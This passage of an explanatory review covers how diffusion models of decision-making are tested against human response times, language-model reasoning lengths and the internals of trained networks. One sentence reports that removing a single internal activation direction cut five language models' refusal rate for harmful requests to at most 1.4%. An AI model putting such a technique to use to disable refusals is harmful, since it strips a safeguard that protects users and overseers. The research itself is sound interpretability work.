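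The formal comparison excluded this person and used the other 93 participants, who each completed 171 trials on average. That is too few to estimate a distribution at every image size, so van Valkenhoef and colleagues divided each response time by the number of locations and pooled the results. For each participant and model, they found the stretch factor that best aligned the model's time scale with the participant's, then measured the largest remaining gap between the two cumulative distributions. In a second analysis, they calculated how probable each person's data were under each model, averaging over plausible stretch factors. The spiking network ranked first in both analyses, the guided diffusion model second and the random one last.

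Mean times can hide such differences, even in a simple search. Suppose an image contains 20 separate fields, and the target is in one of them. A searcher who never looks at the same field twice needs 10.5 looks on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. A searcher who forgets, and picks a field at random each time, needs 20 looks on average, with a standard deviation of 19.5. Doubling the number of fields roughly doubles both means. If the length of a look is unknown, mean times cannot distinguish the two searchers, but the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean can, because it is 55% for the first and 97% for the second.

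The long tail is therefore good evidence against an orderly search in which the searcher remembers every place already checked, but much weaker evidence for the spiking network in particular. Someone who watched the whole image at once, with a small constant chance of noticing the target at each moment, would produce almost the same distribution as the forgetful searcher. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar distributions, and that a system using several mechanisms may produce an ambiguous one.

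The comparison is also limited to three models. The spiking network differs from the guided diffusion model in its memory, in how many locations it examines at once and in its final check, so any of these could explain its better fit. Giving the same network a memory for the fields it had already searched would isolate the effect of memory. A model-recovery study would show how often the method picks the right model from about 171 trials. Without these tests, the result supports a ranking of these three models, but not the broader claim that the distribution reveals the mechanism.

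### How language models add up evidence

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested whether language models accumulate evidence in a task with a known correct rule. The model receives one letter per turn of a conversation and has to report which of two target letters, A or B, appeared more often. The rule is to add 1 for each A, subtract 1 for each B, ignore all other letters, and answer according to the sign of the total. The running total is like the diffusion model's X, but without internal noise or a threshold.

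The experiment used seven models and sequences of 20 to 60 letters. The models had to wait until the last letter before answering. Each model answered the same sequence both immediately and after writing out its reasoning. To measure how much each letter mattered, Xue and colleagues regressed the model's final preference between the two answers on the value of the letter at each position. A model that counted perfectly would give every position the same weight.

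Without reasoning, the models did about as well as guessing in most conditions. The last few letters had by far the most influence, the first had a little, and the middle ones had hardly any. Leaky accumulation also favours late evidence, but it cannot alone explain why the first letters had more influence than the middle ones. If the total kept 90% of its value after each letter, the first of 40 letters would have less than 2% of the weight of the last, and no more influence than the second.

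After reasoning, the weights became nearly equal, as they would in a perfect accumulator. But the written reasoning suggests that, unlike a perfect accumulator, the model built the total after all the evidence had arrived. In most of the trials that Xue and colleagues inspected, it went back over the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and then answered. They caution that they did not test whether the model already held a count internally while it was receiving the letters.

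The token counts also fit a full recount better than a recount that stops at a threshold. Reasoning grew markedly longer as sequences grew, and became only slightly shorter when one target letter was clearly more common. If a model went through the letters again but stopped as soon as one target led by five, and 55% of the target letters favoured one answer, it would read about 20 letters of a 40-letter sequence on average. It would read only about a tenth more if the sequence had 60 letters, whereas a full recount would take 50% longer for 60 letters than for 40.

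Xue and colleagues also had the models play ten games in one conversation, answering without reasoning, and told them after each game whether they were right. The models became more confident but less accurate, and relied even more on the latest letter. The researchers did not fit a diffusion model or test people on the same task, so their results show how these models weight evidence but not how closely they resemble human decision-makers.

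### Token counts and human response times

Other studies compare the length of a model's reasoning with the time people take on the same problems. An early study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), found that the model wrote more about sentences that people find hard to process. It expressed doubt about a deeper similarity, partly because the model often wrote around 1,000 tokens about simple control sentences. *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025) compared three leading models with people in a content moderation experiment, using pairs of options that varied in several features.

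*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the best-known result, from de Varda and colleagues (2025). Across seven reasoning tasks, the within-task correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57. The correlation between task averages was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven points.

Longer problems take people longer to read and may also need more written steps from a model, so part of such a correlation can come from length alone. Arthur (2026) controlled for length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. In the experiment, 120 people each saw 40 of 160 short stories and chose which of two explanations better connected a story's beginning and end. Item length correlated with human response time at 0.67. With length held constant, the correlation between tokens and response times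 ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in reasoning, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, reached 0.33, a difference that chance could easily produce.

These studies relate one token count or one average per problem to human times, which is not enough for a diffusion fit. When a model always chooses the most probable next token, it produces the same count every time, so there is no distribution to fit. Arthur also ran three models 10 to 25 times per item with random sampling, and averaging the runs raised the correlation, for one model from 0.41 to 0.55. A diffusion fit would need the spread across runs that this averaging removed, though 25 runs is far fewer than the 150 or so trials that recovery studies recommend. People also took 9.2 minutes on average to complete the session,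 or just under 14 seconds per item for 40 items, including instructions, whereas Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the diffusion model to much quicker decisions.

### Similar averages, different stopping

A correlation across problems shows that people and models find some of the same problems demanding. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Across 400 visual puzzles, token counts for five reasoning models correlated with human times at 0.16 to 0.30. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. Intuitive reasoning problems showed a similar contrast, although the human difference could be due to chance. On relational reasoning problems, separate analyses of people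 and models found that both took longer when they succeeded, but the models' result reversed in a joint analysis. Each model had made only five to eight errors on that task.

On the puzzles, people's errors were faster than their correct responses, and models' errors were slower. A diffusion model fit might represent this as a variable starting point in people and a variable drift rate or collapsing threshold in models. Wang's simpler explanation is that people sometimes give up early while models keep writing. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped after little work while others tried hard. The diffusion model has no parameter for giving up, which happens without the evidence reaching a threshold.

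The contrast may be flawed. The released data did not identify the participants, so the human result compares different people working on the same puzzle. If careful people are both slower and more accurate, successful attempts will take longer even if nobody gives up early. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the model result likewise compares different models. Repeated attempts by the same people and models would test stopping better.

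Hu and Wang tried to change how long models reason by giving six tasks to two models at low, medium and high settings of a "reasoning effort" parameter. This resembles an instruction to be fast or accurate, which should change the threshold. The correlations with human times stayed almost the same, between 0.24 and 0.91 within tasks, and Hu and Wang concluded that models learn during training how to divide their effort between problems. But the setting barely affected the number of tokens in arithmetic and had only modest effects elsewhere. Hu and Wang suggest that it acts as an upper limit on length. If so, the results are little help in understanding how a model decides to stop before reaching the limit. The stable correlations are also unsurprising, because the token counts hardly changed.

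### Does similar behaviour mean a shared mechanism?

Hu and Wang summarise three critical replies to de Varda and colleagues, all of which question what the correlations mean. Vankov and colleagues found that changing the effort setting had little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, and that a model could write at length about 2 + 2. They suspect that the models have learned to be verbose. Hu argued that the written text may help the model produce its answer without describing the computation behind it. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, and compared a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel further, but the bird flaps its wings and the car burns fuel. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is a real regularity that needs explaining, and did not claim that it shows a shared algorithm.

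The arithmetic results make pure verbosity an unlikely explanation for output length. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums, such as sums of two and three numbers, and the models wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were reliably slower when a sum in digits required carrying, but not when the sum was in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. But many algorithms could produce these results, because any procedure that handles a sum in parts takes more steps when there are more parts, whether or not it accumulates noisy evidence.

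Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a match in one model shows at most that such a model can produce the behaviour. They recommend comparing models that differ in architecture or training to find out which features the match depends on. Hu and Wang describe one such comparison from earlier work. Smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones still produced long traces, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they had learned from. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to affect how a model divides its tokens between problems. Even so, a model could learn to write more about harder problems without keeping a running total of evidence or stopping at a threshold.

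## Checking behavioural inferences against the inside of artificial networks

Researchers can infer from an artificial network's behaviour that it keeps a running total of evidence and stops at a threshold, and then look inside the network to check whether it does. If its weights are available, they can record every unit on every trial, set any unit to a chosen value, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged, a combination that no experiment on a brain allows.

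Examining a language model's internals still takes experiments. Nobody can run the model on every possible prompt, so a claim about how it works rests on a sample of prompts and alterations. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out what such samples can establish.

### Measuring how testable a claim is

He and colleagues consider claims of the form F(θ) > c. Here θ describes how the network's units affect one another, F is some property of that mechanism, and c is a number. The experimenter can take several actions, each of which puts the network in a chosen state, lets it run and records some of its units. If P(a, θ) is the distribution of results from action a, the information distance is

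D* = max over w of { min over θ′ of Σ w(a) × KL[P(a, θ), P(a, θ′)] }

The minimum is over every mechanism θ′ for which the claim is false, and w(a) is the fraction of trials that use action a. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per trial for θ over θ′, measured as the logarithm of a probability ratio. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials between actions optimally.

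If D* is zero, the claim is untestable with those actions, because some mechanism for which it is false produces the same results as the true mechanism, or results arbitrarily close to them. A decision rule that wrongly asserts the claim with probability at most α will therefore also assert it with probability at most α under the true mechanism, however many trials there are. This is a failure of structural identifiability for one claim, not for every parameter. Two mechanisms can produce identical data without making the claim untestable if it is true of both.

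If D* is above zero, any rule that is certain to eventually assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. This is because keeping the error rate down to α requires the evidence against the nearest alternative to reach about log(1/α), and that evidence grows by at most D* per trial on average. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is 3.0, so if D* is 0.01, the rule needs at least 300 trials on average.

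### Two networks with the same outputs

He and colleagues built two small networks for which D* is exactly zero. The first is recurrent and has four units that are either on or off. At each update, every unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, and is correct 78 to 85% of the time. The second is a chain without feedback. Its first unit is random, and each later unit copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability.

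The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain. In both networks, the output matches the input on 57.8% of trials, whatever the starting states of the other units. Yet the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has none. Integrated information measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states would be lost if the system were cut into parts. One contested theory identifies it with consciousness, but the example doesn't depend on that theory, because any property that differs between the two networks would do.

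No number of trials of this kind can separate the chain from the recurrent network. Recording unit 2 after one update gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. In the chain, the recorded state of unit 2 matches the input on 66% of trials. In the recurrent network, it matches on 74% of trials if units 3 and 4 started in the same state, but on only 26% if they started in different states. Each trial therefore supplies roughly 0.18 nats of evidence (measured in natural logarithms), and odds of 20 to 1 require 3.0 nats. Recording all four units reaches the same odds in about four trials. These figures apply to this one pair, and ruling out every network without feedback could take more trials.

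Recording only some of the units can leave the same kind of ambiguity as behaviour does. In a five-unit version with two hidden units, the hidden units affect recordings of the other three only through the product of their fidelities. A unit's fidelity is twice its reliability minus one. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, much as choices alone determine only the product of drift rate and threshold. Setting one of the hidden units directly helps distinguish these cases, but recording for longer does not.

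### What timing could add

The recurrent network and the chain behave identically only two updates after the input. After one or three updates, the recurrent network's output depends on the starting states of the other three units and not on the input, whereas the chain still passes the input along. He and colleagues compared the recurrent output with unit 2 of the chain after one update and with unit 4 after three. The probability of a given output differed between the networks by up to 0.477 after one update and 0.074 after three.

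Behaviour at the shorter delay would therefore be enough to distinguish these two networks. If the other units start in random states, the output after one update matches the input on 50% of trials in the recurrent network and 70% in the chain. With the same imperfect sensor, about 57 trials would give odds of 20 to 1.

If a task lets the network answer when it is ready, one experiment samples many delays, so response times can reveal differences that a fixed delay hides, though they may not. He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a feedforward network that matches it at that delay. The feedforward network uses a separate layer of units for each update. If every layer can send its own output, the two networks also match at every earlier delay. Under the same stopping rule, they would then have the same response times, except on trials that take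 more updates than the feedforward network has layers.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of six binary digits contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The researchers copied activity from one run to another to find which units carried the running answer. Suppose the network reads 100, which has an odd number of ones, in the first run and 110, which has an even number, in the second. The researchers copy the activity of some hidden units from the second run into the first, then let the network read 100 as the remaining three digits. If the copied units carry the answer so far, the network should report odd, as if it had read 110100. Without the copied activity, it would report even.

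They measured how often each possible set of units passed this test. The smallest set that passed more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The size of this set could not be inferred from a network's accuracy.

The cut-off exaggerates some of these differences. Two networks may work in nearly the same way, yet one counts as needing two units because its best pair succeeds 91% of the time, while the other counts as needing at least three because its best pair succeeds 89% of the time. Claims close to the cut-off also take far more interventions to establish. If the best set succeeds 94% of the time, showing that it exceeds 90% takes at least 293 interventions on average. At 91%, it takes at least 5,230 on average, and the practical test that He and colleagues devised took a median of about 22,500.

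The language-model results are similar. Six versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with at least 98.9% accuracy. He and colleagues ran the same kind of swap on attention heads, the components that move information between words. With a cut-off of 90%, the original model needed three heads. The other five, which differed from one another only in the random seed used for training, each needed two.

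They then tested 223 claims about circuits in seven larger models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, after recording a predicted range for the number of interventions each claim would take. They established 220 of the claims, and 89% of those took a number of interventions within the predicted range. The other three claims concerned sets whose success rate was almost exactly at the cut-off. To recall capital cities, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while smaller and larger models in the same family needed three. In five models, removing one direction of internal activity cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

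These claims are about circuits, not diffusion-model parameters. Nobody fitted a drift rate or threshold to any of these networks, and the tasks had no response times to fit. Knowing that three heads carry an answer doesn't show how the network arrived at it. The warning that equally good performance can come from different internal mechanisms still applies to response-time models, as does the method of checking.

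### Rats and networks that switch between rules

Accuracy is a crude measure of behaviour, and a finer one might reveal more about the mechanism. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested this with rats and artificial networks that performed the same task. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses, each from the left or right and each high or low in pitch. In some blocks they had to report which side had more pulses, and in others which pitch was more common. A pulse's location should therefore affect the choice only when the rats have to report the side.

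Pagan and colleagues showed mathematically that a network can achieve this in three ways, or in a mix of them. In their account, the position of neural activity along a "choice axis" represents the accumulated evidence. A pulse pushes the activity in some direction, and after the network settles, part of that push ends up as movement along the axis.

Suppose the network settles by converting half of any sideways push into movement along the axis. The three mechanisms can then produce the same final movement of 1 unit when location matters and none when it does not:

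| Mechanism | When location matters | When it does not | When the difference appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change of input | Push of 1 along the axis | No push | At once |
| Indirect change of input | Sideways push of 2, half converted | No push | As the network settles |
| Change of internal dynamics | Sideways push of 2, half converted | Sideways push of 2, none converted | As the network settles |

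Pagan and colleagues built networks ranging from entirely direct to not direct at all. The networks' psychometric curves, which plot choices against the strength of the evidence, looked alike, and so did their neural activity when averaged in the standard way.

The effect of pulses at different times did distinguish the mechanisms. If the difference between contexts takes time to develop, a pulse just before the decision produces only part of it. With a settling time constant of 0.2 s, for example, a pulse 1 s before the decision produces 99% of the full difference, and a pulse 0.1 s before produces 39%. Under the direct mechanism, both pulses produce the full difference. A researcher can estimate this pattern from choices alone.

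The behavioural pattern varied greatly between rats that all performed well. Pagan and colleagues compared this pattern with recordings from the frontal cortex of seven rats, measuring how quickly context changed the neural response to a pulse. The two measures correlated at −0.73, and the theory predicts a negative correlation. The researchers used pulses from the first half of the trial for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so the same pulses could not have produced the correlation by chance.

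Finer behavioural measures therefore predicted the mechanism only partly. The correlation, across 14 points from seven animals, accounts for about half of the variation. Behaviour also cannot distinguish an indirect change of input from a change of internal dynamics, because both take effect gradually. That distinction matters for anatomy, since the first could happen in an earlier sensory area, while the second has to happen in the decision area itself. Each rat whose choices Pagan and colleagues plotted after training had completed more than 120,000 trials, far more than a human volunteer could.

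When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks by the usual method, most relied on a change in their internal dynamics. Earlier researchers had found this mechanism in trained networks and proposed it as the leading candidate for the brain. The rats used a wider range of mechanisms. A mechanism found in every trained network may therefore reflect the training method more than the task.

Other networks differ in their behaviour as well as their internals, as the title of *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* indicates. That paper also cites evidence that mice can change strategy within a session. If they do, one set of fitted parameters would average over two strategies.

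### Networks trained to make human errors

Researchers usually train networks to do a task as well as possible, but people and animals make characteristic mistakes. In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained networks to reproduce these mistakes too, reasoning that the mistakes contain information about the mechanism.

In Radmard and colleagues' visual memory task, a participant sees two coloured items in different places, waits, receives a cue to one of the places and reports the colour that was there. People sometimes report the other item's colour, which is called a swap error, and they do so more often when the items are close together. Networks trained for accuracy made no swap errors, even when the researchers moved the items closer together or added internal noise.

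Training a network on behaviour takes more data than any experiment provides, so Radmard and colleagues generated artificial responses from a statistical model of swap errors. They set the model's parameters by hand to produce typical human patterns, rather than fitting them to particular people. They then trained the networks using diffusion models, a technique from image generation that is unrelated to the DDM. The network learns to turn noise into a realistic response step by step.

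In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques doing a similar task, neurons represented the two items' colours in perpendicular planes of activity before the cue. During the cue, the planes rotated until they were parallel. Networks trained for accuracy did not reproduce the full rotation, nor did those trained by the new technique on data without swaps. Networks trained on data with swaps in 5 to 10% of trials did reproduce it. The monkeys made swaps on about 10% of trials.

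Errors in the training data made the networks' activity more realistic, which is encouraging because the networks were not trained on the neural recordings. But the comparison covers only one feature of the activity in two animals, and other circuits might produce the same rotation. Training many networks on the same errors and comparing their internals, as He and colleagues did for accuracy, would show how far the errors determine the mechanism. A new prediction from the networks is that swaps should be more common on trials when the two planes are already closer to parallel before the cue.

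Radmard and colleagues did not model response times, though they mention this as a possible extension. They altered the noise inside trained networks, and the effect depended on the circuit. Removing noise from a network that made swap errors restored nearly optimal behaviour, but adding noise to an accurate network produced no swaps.

### Altering a network and refitting the diffusion model

A more direct test would apply the cross-fitting already done on simulated neural circuits to a network trained to make two-choice decisions. Researchers would alter the network's noise, gain or stopping rule, then fit a diffusion model to its choices and response times, counted in processing steps, to see which parameters changed.

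The table shows the results expected if the network accumulates evidence exactly as the diffusion model does, with the first participant's values (v = 0.10, a = 0.14, t0 = 0.30 s and s = 0.10). The fits hold s fixed at 0.10, and steps are converted to seconds.

| Alteration inside the network | Fitted v | Fitted a | Fitted t0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise raised by a quarter | 0.08 | 0.112 | 0.30 s |
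| Signal amplified by a quarter, noise unchanged | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.30 s |
| Running total amplified by a quarter, noise included | 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.30 s |
| Threshold lowered to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 s |
| Threshold replaced by a deadline | 0.26 | 0.054 | 0.96 s |

A change of gain can alter either the drift rate or the threshold, depending on whether it also amplifies the noise. In the last row, the network always stops after 0.72 s of accumulation and picks whichever answer is ahead, which gives the usual accuracy of 80.2%. If the duration of the remaining stages has a standard deviation of 0.05 s, the EZ formulas give the values shown, including a threshold, even though the network has none. A researcher who varied the difficulty would notice the problem, because the network would take just as long over hard stimuli as over easy ones.

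The test is worth running because networks that learn a task may not follow this table. Adding noise to every unit might also weaken the signal or push activity into a range where the network works differently, so the researcher would need to record the units and confirm that each alteration changed only what it was meant to. Whoever fits the diffusion model should not know which alteration produced which data, as in the study by Dutilh and colleagues. The test should also include networks built to use different mechanisms, since those that Pagan and colleagues trained were so alike.

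A brief search found no published study that checked behavioural inferences against the inside of a network trained on its task. The closest cases use biophysical circuits, whose structure researchers copy from the brain. *Identifying control ensembles for information processing within the cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic circuit* fits the diffusion model to the choices and response times of many tuned versions of one such circuit. *Competing neural representations of choice shape evidence accumulation in humans* fits a hierarchical version of the diffusion model to the same kind of circuit.

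Suitable trained networks already exist. The learning network in *Spiking neural models for decision-making tasks with learning* is very close to the diffusion model, so researchers could use it to check whether the expected changes appear under favourable conditions. In RTNet, an image-recognition network, they could change the threshold or the noise in the weights, then fit the diffusion model to the step counts.
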